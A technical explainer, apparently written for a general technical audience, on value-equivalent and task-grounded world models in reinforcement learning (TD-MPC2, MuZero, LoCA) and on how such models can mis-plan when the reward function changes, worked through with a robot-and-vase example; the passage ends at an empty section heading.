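# Task-grounded world models when the reward function changes

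## World models, reward functions and what it means to change the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that assigns it, the reward function, defines the task. A robot that earns a point for each parcel it delivers has a different task from one that loses a point for each collision, even if both move through the same building. Some agents learn only how to behave, while others also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions, and use it to test possible plans before acting.

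An agent should be able to keep its world model when its reward changes. If a robot has learned how a building is laid out and its owner decides to reward something else, the robot should need only the new reward and some time to plan, because the building is the same. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), traces the first description of this kind of transfer to Atkeson and Santamaria, who in 1997 changed the reward in a pendulum swing-up task after 100 trials. The agent with a model adapted much faster and needed less new data. Whether a present-day agent would do the same depends on what its model has learned to predict. Some models learn to predict everything the agent observes. A task-grounded model learns only from quantities tied to the reward of a task, and nothing in its training requires it to keep other information.

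### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) writes as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the agent can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $p(s'|s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less.

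A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting, a probability for each action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of future reward from each state if the agent follows that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \,\big]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for the action that the agent takes $k$ steps after the start. Nobody has to add up the infinite sum directly. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next, and this gives a way to compute values step by step. One takes any guess $v$ and replaces it with

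$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|s) \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \Big)$$

This is the Bellman update, written for finitely many states and actions. When repeated, it converges to $v_\pi$ from any starting guess. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent improves its policy by preferring actions with higher action values.

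A robot is at a junction, state S. The action "left" leads to L, a corridor where the robot breaks a vase, and "right" leads to R, a corridor with nothing to break. Leaving either corridor earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode at G, while the move out of S earns nothing. The discount is 0.9. If all values start at 0, the first round of Bellman updates gives L and R the value 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and leaves S at 0, because L and R were both still 0. The second round gives S the value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and further rounds change nothing. These values are the same whether the robot always goes left, always goes right or tosses a coin. Reward and value therefore don't distinguish L from R, even though the robot breaks a vase only in L.

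### Planning with a learned model

In the real building, the robot cannot jump back to S to find out what the other corridor holds, but a model lets it simulate doing so. Moerland and colleagues define a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics, which means the agent can query any state and action, in any order and any number of times. By far the most common kind is the forward model, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state.

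The term "model" does not always include the reward. Grimm and colleagues include it, defining a learned model as a pair $(\tilde r, \tilde p)$ of approximate reward and approximate dynamics. The survey also treats the reward as technically part of the model but focuses on the dynamics, since the reward adds only one number to the prediction and is usually easier to learn. When the reward changes, it is useful to keep the two separate, because the agent may be able to reuse $\tilde p$ but has to replace $\tilde r$.

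With a model in hand, an agent can plan by running Bellman updates with $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ in place of the true functions. It can also simulate. In model predictive control the agent imagines many short sequences of actions, scores each by the reward that the model predicts, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans afresh from wherever it lands. Sequences of a few steps miss everything that happens later, so many agents add a learned estimate of the value at the end of the imagined path. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent for simulated robot control that scores a sequence of $H$ steps as

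$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(\mathbf{z}_h, \mathbf{a}_h) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(\mathbf{z}_H, \mathbf{a}_H)$$

where $\mathbf{z}_h$ is the model's internal description of the state at step $h$, $R$ the predicted reward and $Q$ the learned action value.

The second term matters a good deal once the reward changes. Suppose an engineer replaces $R$ but leaves $Q$ unchanged. With a horizon of five steps, the agent would plan with the new reward for those five steps and with the old one after that. If the discount is 0.99 and the reward is the same at every step, the first term accounts for about 5% of the score and the second for about 95%.

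### Which parts hold the old reward

TD-MPC2 makes a convenient specimen because its parts have names and separate jobs. An encoder $h$ turns an observation into a latent state, a compact list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$. The latent dynamics $d$ predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. A reward predictor $R$ and a value function $Q$ read their estimates off the latent state, and a policy suggests actions that the planner uses as some of its candidates. The agent has no decoder, meaning no part that turns a latent state back into an observation. Hansen and colleagues train the encoder, dynamics, reward predictor and value function together, on one objective:

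$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \Big( \|\mathbf{z}'_t - \mathrm{sg}(h(\mathbf{s}'_t))\|_2^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t) \Big)\right]$$

The first term compares the predicted next latent state $\mathbf{z}'_t$ with the encoding of the observation that followed; "sg" means that this target is held fixed when the network's weights are updated. The other two terms penalise errors in predicted reward and predicted value (CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of error), and $\lambda$ gives less weight to steps further ahead. The value target $q_t$ is a Bellman update, which adds the observed reward to the discounted value of the next latent state under the current policy.

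The reward predictor and the value function obviously depend on the old reward, since the predictor imitates it and the value function sums it. The policy depends on it indirectly, because training pushes the policy towards actions with high $Q$. An engineer who changes the reward will expect to retrain all three.

The true dynamics $p$ of the building do not depend on the reward $r$, but learned dynamics can. In TD-MPC2, errors in reward and value flow back into both $d$ and $h$, so the old task helps determine which states the latent representation distinguishes. The first term of the objective offers only limited protection, because it trains the model to predict its own encoding. In the vase example, an encoder that gave L and R the same code would incur no extra loss on this term or on the other two. This does not prove that training would merge the two corridors. The first term provides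 a signal that does not come from the reward, which makes TD-MPC2 an impure case of a task-grounded model. But nothing in the objective rules out the merger. If it happens, the encoder becomes the most awkward part to repair, because even a well-trained new reward predictor cannot distinguish two states with the same code.

The coupling is deliberate. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of TD-MPC2, called its model "task-oriented" and contrasted it with earlier models that were trained to predict states or video, separately from any policy or value. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. Grimm and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to what planning will use. This leads them to value-equivalent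 models, which give the same Bellman updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and functions.

Recent work still uses this design. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) trains an agent called Newt on 200 tasks at once. Newt keeps the same parts and three-term objective, and adds a language instruction as an input. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the design as joint training of dynamics, value, reward and policy.

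### What can change in a reward

Strictly speaking, changing the reward means replacing $r$ while keeping the states, actions, dynamics and discount the same. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes this as a family of decision processes that share everything except the reward function. Moving a robot from a simulator to a real floor doesn't fit this definition because the dynamics change. Some reward changes are much harder for an agent to adapt to than others.

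The mildest change to a reward function is a new set of weights on known features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$, where the feature vector $\phi(s)$ lists measurable properties of a state, such as whether the robot has delivered a parcel and how much battery it has used, and $w$ says how much each one counts. An owner who starts to care more about the battery changes only $w$. An agent that can predict the features can therefore predict the reward for any given $w$. But if the old reward was parcels minus battery use and the model learned to predict only that difference, the agent can't separate the two features to reweight them, even though the designer knows both.

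A reward can also change in only one region of the environment. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) isolates this case with a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 in the first task and 1 in the second, while T2 gives 2 in both. This change reverses the best policy almost everywhere. With a discount of 0.9, for instance, an agent should take up to six extra steps to reach a reward twice as large. The best policy therefore switches from T1 to T2 in every state whose distances to the two differ by six steps or fewer, except in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave. A correct model of the dynamics would still be correct after the change, but the old value function is wrong nearly everywhere.

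The hardest change for a task-grounded model is to a reward that depends on variables no earlier reward depended on. The vase is one example, because under the old reward it did not affect any number the agent had to predict.

Whether a new reward falls under this case or the first depends on the agent's features as well as the reward. If the agent has a feature for broken vases, a penalty for them only changes the weights. Without such a feature, the penalty lies outside the span of the agent's features, which is the set of rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Methods that fit weights to a new reward then return the nearest reward they can express. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that least squares, the usual fitting method, recovers the reward exactly if it lies in the span of the learned features.

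### How the new reward reaches the agent

An agent needs a way to find out what the new reward is, and the most convenient is a formula. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) assumes access to the true reward function and uses it to score trajectories predicted by a learned dynamics model, so a new task needs only a new formula. This works because the model predicts the same variables that the formula uses. If a model instead predicts latent codes and has no decoder, the planner cannot directly use a formula about the position of a vase. Someone would first have to apply the formula to recorded observations and train a new reward predictor on the results.

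That amounts to the next form of delivery, a set of labelled states: pairs $(s_i, r_i)$ of a state and its reward. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, allow either form in their definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent must act well on a new reward at once, without further training or planning. They reserve "truly zero-shot" for the formula and call the labelled version few-shot. On this definition ordinary world models fall short even with a perfect formula, because they must plan again for each reward. From labelled states, an agent with features $\phi$ can estimate the weights by regression:

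$$z_r = \arg\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\big(r(s) - \phi(s)^\top z\big)^2\right]$$

Touati and colleagues describe the set of samples needed as relatively small. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, are more concerned about the effort of labelling them. Labelling takes almost no effort in a simulator, but outside one the original training data may be missing or proprietary, and a person may have to supply the labels. If the agent sees through a camera, even judging success from a single image can be difficult.

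In the remaining case, the agent learns about the new reward only by receiving it as it acts. Rupf and colleagues' method for this case keeps a range of plausible weights and tries the most promising behaviour among them. It typically identified the task within a handful of episodes, on agents whose features already suited the reward. A language instruction alone does not remove the need to learn from rewards. Newt receives an instruction specifying the task, but Hansen and colleagues still use further reinforcement learning to adapt it to tasks outside its training set.

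LoCA severely limits what the agent can learn about the new reward from experience. After the change, every episode starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent sees that T1 now gives a reward of 1 but sees nothing outside the zone. It has to use its model to work out what the change means elsewhere. Wan and colleagues compared three simple agents on a small grid, all with learned models stored as tables. All three learned the first task about equally fast, but only one adapted to the second. It had a one-step model and ran its Bellman updates on states drawn at random from the whole grid. Another had the same model but updated only the state it was in, so its values outside the zone stayed the same. The last predicted two steps ahead from the current state and a single action. Its predictions implicitly took the second action from the policy it had been following, which by then was the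 best policy for the old reward. Its learned dynamics therefore depended on the old task, even though the model had no encoder.

Both agents that failed ended up moving back and forth for a return near zero. They scored below a model-free agent that kept going to T1 and collecting its reward of 1.

Agents built on neural networks also keep the old reward in the stored experience they train on. If they keep this data, the old reward labels for T1 continue to train the reward predictor toward the wrong value. If they replace it with data only from the zone around T1, the network forgets what it had learned about rewards everywhere else.

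## How value-equivalent models are defined and trained

The three agents in the LoCA grid kept their models in tables, with an entry for every state and action. A robot with a camera has far too many possible observations for that, so its model has to leave things out. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. It treats an error about the pattern of the carpet the same as an error about a wall, so it can't be used to decide what to leave out. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called such a loss "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem and the algorithm that will solve it. They proposed value-aware model learning, which fits the model with a loss that depends on the value function. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues made the same criticism and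 worked out which models an agent could plan with without losing performance.

### Equivalence for chosen policies and functions

Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the Bellman update under the learned model $(\tilde r, \tilde p)$. The designer chooses a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to these two sets if

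$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ need not be the value functions of any policy. Planning starts from a guess and passes through many intermediate functions, and the model has to update those correctly too.

In the building with the vase, a model could wrongly predict that "left" leads from S to R instead of L. For a robot that goes left, the true update at S gives $0.9\,v(L)$ and the model's update gives $0.9\,v(R)$, which are equal whenever $v(L) = v(R)$. This holds for every function produced by planning from all-zero values, because $v(L)$ and $v(R)$ go from 0 to 1 together and stay there. The wrong model is therefore value equivalent to the building for every policy and every function that such planning produces. An agent that plans with it computes the right values, even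 though the model never predicts the broken vase when the robot goes left.

This works because the functions with $v(L) = v(R)$ form a closed set: a Bellman update of any one of them, under any policy, gives another. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if planning starts inside a closed set, any model that is value equivalent for all policies and all functions in that set leads to the same solution as the true model. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, applies the idea to predicted states. A predicted state only has to lie on the same level set of the value function as the state that actually follows, meaning that the two have the same value, as L and R do.

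### How the two sets narrow the choice of model

Each policy or function the designer adds is another constraint on the model, so the class of value-equivalent models can shrink but never grow. If $\mathcal{V}$ gains a function that is 1 at L and 0 elsewhere, the update for going left from S is 0.9 under the true model and 0 under the wrong one, which rules out the wrong model. The true model satisfies every constraint, and it is the only model that does when the sets contain all policies and all functions. In that case, if the agent's network cannot represent the true model, it cannot represent any value-equivalent model.

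Some additions change nothing. If the learned reward is correct, the two updates differ by

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \gamma\,(P_\pi - \tilde P_\pi)\,v$$

where $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under $\pi$, and $\tilde P_\pi$ is the model's version of it. The right-hand side is linear in $v$. If it is zero for $v_1$ and for $v_2$, it is zero for every weighted sum of them. A model that is equivalent for the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ is thus equivalent for their whole span, and a new function matters only if it lies outside that span. This is Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper. It covers policies as well, with the extra freedom that the weights may differ from state to state. One policy per action, which always takes that action, is enough to cover every policy there is.

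Grimm and colleagues also bound the size of the class that remains when the reward is known and there are finitely many states and actions. Without any constraint, a model has one list of $|\mathcal{S}|$ probabilities for each state and action. Each list must sum to one, so there are $(|\mathcal{S}|-1)|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ numbers to choose freely. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, all independent in the sense just described, the dimension of the class is at most

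$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free dimensions. If the designer uses 4 independent policies, the most that 4 actions allow, the bound with a single function is 360, which excludes nothing. With 5 independent functions the bound is 10 × (40 − 20) = 200, and with 10 it is 0, so only the true dynamics remain.

The bound is loose at that end because it doesn't use the constraint that probabilities sum to one. A constant function rules out no models, since its average is the same under any dynamics. Any non-constant function adds one equation for each of the 40 state-action pairs, which leaves at most 320 dimensions.

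The formula multiplies the number of policies by the number of functions, so too few of either keeps the bound high. With one policy, even 10 functions lower the bound only to 300, because a policy that takes one action in each state provides no information about the other three actions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) points out that value-aware methods do not address identifiability, the question of whether an agent's values determine its dynamics.

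### Fitting a model to values

To train such a model, Grimm and colleagues minimise the mismatch directly:

$$\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \big\| \mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \big\|$$

The agent doesn't know the true update, but it can estimate it by averaging $r + \gamma v(s')$ over its recorded transitions. Farahmand and colleagues' original loss is similar, but it takes the error for the worst function in the set instead of summing over all of them. Even if the agent's network could represent a value-equivalent model, maximum likelihood may select a different one, because the most likely model is a compromise across all policies and functions, including those the planner will never use.

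The designer must still choose $\mathcal{V}$. If the agent computes values as weighted sums of fixed features, $\mathcal{V}$ can be the set of those features, since every value function the agent can represent lies in their span. Otherwise, the designer can use the value functions of randomly generated policies, or functions sampled at random from those the agent's network can represent.

Grimm and colleagues tested these choices on three small problems: Four Rooms (a grid of connected rooms), a game of catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected transitions with a random policy, fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence, planned with each, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. They also varied the rank of the model's transition matrix, which limits how many independent patterns of movement it can represent. The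 value-equivalent models gave better policies in almost every case, and the gap was widest when the rank was most restricted. This supports the argument about capacity, though only for the reward each agent had trained on.

### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition compares the model with the environment after a single Bellman update. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this to order-$k$ equivalence, which compares them after $k$ updates. The model's intermediate results may be wrong as long as the $k$-th is right. For a set of functions closed under Bellman updates, a model that is equivalent at order 2 is also equivalent at orders 4, 6 and 8, because these repeat a two-update step that already agrees, but a model that is equivalent at order 4 may not be at order 2. Multiplying the order by a whole number therefore enlarges the class of equivalent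 models or leaves it unchanged.

As $k$ goes to infinity, the starting function stops mattering and $\mathcal{V}$ drops out of the definition. The only remaining condition is that the model and the environment converge to the same values:

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

Under proper value equivalence, the designer chooses only a set of policies. For each policy $\pi$, the only check is whether applying the model's Bellman update for $\pi$ once leaves the true value function $v_\pi$ unchanged.

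Under the original definition, only the true model is value equivalent for all policies and all functions. Proper value equivalence can allow many models even with all policies, because it uses only the value functions for one reward, and these may all give the same value to two different states, as they do for L and R. A model in which "left" leads to L with probability 0.3 and to R otherwise still gives every policy its true values, which makes it properly value equivalent to the building. The same is true of a model that swaps the corridors, in which the robot breaks the vase exactly when it turns right.

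Proposition 3 of the 2021 paper states this for any environment whose state splits into two parts, $s = (x, y)$, where the value of every policy in the set depends on $x$ alone. The paper's example of $y$ is the background of an image. A properly value-equivalent model can have arbitrary dynamics for $y$, so the modeled background may freeze, flicker or change with the robot's actions without affecting planning for the original reward. A model with order-one equivalence for all functions must also get $y$ right. The proposition applies to a vase as well as a background, provided that $y$ does not affect any value under the present reward.

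Many inaccurate models are properly value equivalent for all policies, and the agent can use any of them to find an optimal policy. If a policy is optimal in such a model, its value there is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. The model's values equal the true values for every policy, so the policy is also optimal in the environment. This argument compares values only under the original reward, so it gives no assurance for a new one.

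The proof still works if $\Pi$ contains only the deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. The resulting class of models is at least as large as the class for all policies, and sometimes larger. It is also the largest class for which planning is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. If the designer leaves out even one deterministic policy and it is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and planning may pick a worse one.

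Grimm and colleagues checked these results on a version of Four Rooms with random transitions. They trained 120 models at each of six orders, from 1 to infinity, and the trained models were more varied at higher orders, as predicted. When they limited the rank of the transition matrices, models trained only for deterministic policies led to better plans than models trained for all policies. Requiring equivalence for fewer policies leaves a larger class of valid models, which is more likely to contain one that a low-rank model can represent. They also traced the environment's best policy through one properly value-equivalent model. The path included many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow, but these errors cancelled out in the values, so the model still gave the correct value for every policy.

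### How MuZero trains its model

MuZero, the best-known agent of this kind, learns to play games without being given their rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It has three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a hidden state $s^0$. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy $\mathbf{p}^k$ and a value $v^k$.

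Before each move, MuZero encodes what it has observed and runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by growing a tree of hidden states. Each simulation starts at the root and works down the tree, favouring actions with a high estimated value and actions that have a high probability under the predicted policy but that the search has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, it applies the dynamics function once to add a new hidden state and the prediction function once to evaluate it. It then goes back up the path and updates the average value of each action, using the predicted rewards and the discounted value of the new state. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then samples an action with a probability that depends on how often the search visited it. These visit frequencies form the search policy $\pi_t$, and the search also produces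 its own estimate of the current state's value.

For training, the agent draws a stretch of past play from storage and encodes the observations at its start, time $t$. From there it unrolls the model for five steps, feeding in the actions it really took. At each step it predicts a reward, a value and a policy, and compares them with what it has on record:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k) \Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

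Here $u_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received, and $\pi_{t+k}$ is the policy the search produced at that step. The value target $z_{t+k}$ is the final result in a board game, while in Atari it is the sum of the next several discounted rewards plus the discounted value the search gave to the state after them. The last term of the loss keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors. Better predictions improve the search, which then produces better policy and value targets for the next round.

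Unlike TD-MPC2's objective, MuZero's has no term for the latent states. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) points out that the hidden state after $k$ imagined steps only has to yield the right reward, value and policy, and need not match the encoding of what the agent observed $k$ steps later. In this respect, MuZero is a much purer task-grounded model than TD-MPC2. Many later agents have gone back to some form of latent prediction. According to *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025), this lets the model learn meaningful transitions before the value estimates are any good. This is especially helpful when rewards are rare.

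The search requires little of the model beyond these three predictions. MuZero checks move legality only at the root of the tree, where it can consult the real game. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to predict moves that never occur. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier agent that searched with the true rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score over 57 Atari games was about 20 times the human level. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained agent up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and search with the learned model still worked as well as search with a perfect simulator. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well with just one, which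 amounts to following the policy network. Much of its skill at Atari therefore comes from the policy, so high scores there are weak evidence about the quality of the model.

### What MuZero's loss guarantees

The 2021 paper connects this loss to proper value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues simplify MuZero somewhat, with squared errors throughout and the assumption that the search's value estimate equals the network's. They also assume that the error in the value estimate is reasonably smooth across states. Then, for the policy $\pi$ that the agent is following and an unroll of $K$ steps,

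$$\big\| v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\|^2 \;\le\; C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{MuZero's loss}\big]$$

for some constant $C$. The left-hand side measures how far $K$ of the model's updates move the true value function, and it is zero if the model is properly value equivalent for $\pi$. Reducing MuZero's loss pushes this error down.

But this covers a single policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires all deterministic policies. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, one policy and its value function impose only ten equations, one per state, on 360 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2020. They suggested that MuZero may come close to covering the policies and functions that planning needs, because its model follows particular sequences of actions and predicts a distribution of values as well as a policy. They offered this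 as a possible reason for MuZero's strong results but did not prove it.

The 2021 paper tests whether more policies help by storing earlier versions of the agent's policy with their value functions and training the model to predict those values too. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, the median score improved slightly but significantly. The extra policies all came from training on the same reward, so they widen $\Pi$ but add no information about variables the reward leaves out.

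### Random transitions

As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, MuZero's loss compares the model's value predictions with targets from real experience. When transitions are random, a prediction and its target can come from different states. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to A, worth 10, or B, worth 0, and a perfect model samples them with the same probabilities. When the model samples A, the real episode has still gone to B half the time, so the target for A's value is 10 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The best single prediction for A is therefore 5, and likewise for B, so the loss pulls both values towards the average even though the model is correct.

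*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves that this bias arises for any non-constant value function. The paper compares MuZero's loss with that of IterVAML, a later form of value-aware model learning that trains the model to match the current value estimate at the next real state and updates the value function separately. When a simulated humanoid learned to run with little noise in its actions, the two losses worked about equally well. At the highest noise level, the agent with MuZero's loss did no better than one trained without any value-based model loss, while the IterVAML agent's performance dropped less.

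Two years later Voelcker and colleagues traced the fault to randomness in the model, rather than in the environment. When a model samples its predictions, the loss adds a penalty equal to the variance of the sampled values, so training favours models with too little variance. They correct the model's loss by estimating that variance from several samples and subtracting it. The value function instead needs an ordinary update on real states. The correction clearly improved an agent with a MuZero-style loss on humanoid tasks, but made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

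The original MuZero avoids this version of the problem because its dynamics function is deterministic, so it always returns the same next state for a given state and action. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can be value equivalent for a given value function even if the environment is random. In the example with A and B, it would predict a single hidden state worth 5, which doesn't exist in the environment. The average value is correct, but the model loses the information that there were two possible outcomes and what they were.

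## Why a value-equivalent model can plan wrongly for a new reward

In the building with the vase, the model that swaps the corridors gives every policy its correct value, so an agent that plans with it loses no reward as long as leaving either corridor gives a reward of 1. Suppose the owner finds the broken vases and subtracts 2 from the reward for leaving L. Leaving L then gives 1 − 2 = −1, while leaving R still gives 1. The building hasn't changed, and the robot receives the correct formula for the new reward.

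### The wrong turn

In the real environment, turning left leads to L, which is now worth −1, so the true value of "left" at the junction is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The true value of "right" is 0.9. In the swapped model, "left" leads to R, so the robot computes 0.9 for "left" and −0.9 for "right". It turns left, breaks the vase and gets −0.9. Choosing at random would average 0, so planning with this model is worse than choosing at random. More Bellman updates don't help, because the values have already converged.

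The same ambiguity arises in a maze where the only reward is for reaching a goal. The best achievable value of a state then depends only on its distance from the goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* points out that these values can be used to tell whether an action brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant states it leads to.

Some wrong models still lead to the correct choice. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching L that a model assigns to "left", and $q$ the probability it assigns to "right", with R as the only alternative. Any $p$ and $q$ are consistent with the old values. Under the new reward, the model's values for the two turns are $0.9(1-2p)$ and $0.9(1-2q)$, so the agent correctly turns right whenever $p$ is greater than $q$, which is true of half of all possible pairs. A model with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0$ is badly wrong about the left turn, but its values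 are 0.36 for "left" and 0.9 for "right", so the agent still turns right and doesn't break the vase.

An encoder that gives L and R the same code causes a different failure. If the robot has recorded both corridors equally often, half the reward labels for that code are −1 and half are 1, so the reward predictor learns to predict the average, 0. Both turns lead to the same code, so they get the same score however much data the robot records. Here, both score 0. If the robot had recorded R four times as often as L, the average would be 0.6 and both turns would score 0.54.

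| Model | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | −0.9 | 0.9 | right |
| Swapped corridors | 0.9 | −0.9 | left |
| "Left" reaches L with probability 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.9 | right |
| L and R share a code | 0 | 0 | tie |

### The general error

The same calculation works for any environment with finitely many states. Fix a policy, and let $P$ and $\tilde P$ be the true and learned tables of transition probabilities under it. Let $r'$ be the new reward, $v'$ the policy's true value under that reward, and $\tilde v'$ the value that the agent computes with the learned dynamics and the correct $r'$. Each value function is left unchanged by its own Bellman update:

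$$v' = r' + \gamma P v', \qquad \tilde v' = r' + \gamma \tilde P \tilde v'$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the reward. Adding and subtracting $\gamma \tilde P v'$ then gives

$$\tilde v' - v' = \gamma \tilde P(\tilde v' - v') + \gamma(\tilde P - P)v'$$

and solving for the difference gives

$$\tilde v' - v' = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \tilde P)^{-1}(\tilde P - P)\,v'$$

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) derives this identity for action values, with the signs reversed, to work out how much data an agent needs to plan well with a maximum-likelihood model. The derivation does not assume anything about how the agent learned its model, so the identity also holds for a value-equivalent model.

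The factor $(\tilde P - P)v'$ is the one-step error. For each state, it is the average new value of the next state under the model minus the average under the real dynamics. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma\tilde P + \gamma^2\tilde P^2 + \cdots$, so it adds up these errors, with discounting, along the path that the model predicts. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a mirror-image version, which adds up errors along the real path and measures them with the model's values. The version above is more useful when the reward changes, because $v'$ doesn't depend on the model.

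For the policy that turns left, the swapped model's one-step error is $v'(R) - v'(L) = 1 - (-1) = 2$ at S and zero everywhere else. The robot passes S once, so the total error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the difference between the model's value of 0.9 and the true value of −0.9. For the policy that turns right, the error is −1.8. If the robot chooses its turn by coin toss, the two errors cancel and the model gives the correct value of 0, so a test using only that policy would not reveal the problem.

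### When the error vanishes

Grimm and colleagues showed that a value-equivalent model with the correct old reward has zero one-step error for every weighted sum of the functions it was fitted to. If $v'$ is such a sum and the policy is one the model covers, the model gives the correct new values in every state.

In the building, the swapped model is correct for exactly the functions that give L and R the same value. If the owner charged 2 for leaving either corridor, both would be worth −1 and the model would still be correct. It would also be correct if the owner charged 2 for choosing "left" at S and both corridors paid 1 as before. L and R would still have equal values, and the model would give −2 + 0.9 = −1.1 for "left" and 0.9 for "right", which are the true values. Charging only for leaving L would also penalise the robot for going through L, but the model would then be wrong because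 L and R would have different values.

Proper value equivalence gives less protection. MuZero's loss encourages a model to be properly value equivalent for a single policy. Such a model only has to handle that policy's old value function, including when it is scaled or shifted by a constant. For that policy, a new reward is therefore safe if it is the old one multiplied by a number or shifted by the same amount in every state. Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so this protection hardly extends to new tasks.

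A further problem arises if the model's old reward was wrong as well as its dynamics. Value equivalence is a condition on the reward and the dynamics together, so errors in one can cancel errors in the other. For example, a model in which "left" ends the episode immediately with a reward of 0.9 gives every policy its correct old value. If an engineer then supplies the correct new reward, which is 0 for the turn itself, the model's value for "left" falls to 0, while the true value is −0.9. Supplying the correct old reward would also have made the model's value for "left" wrong.

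### How large the error can be

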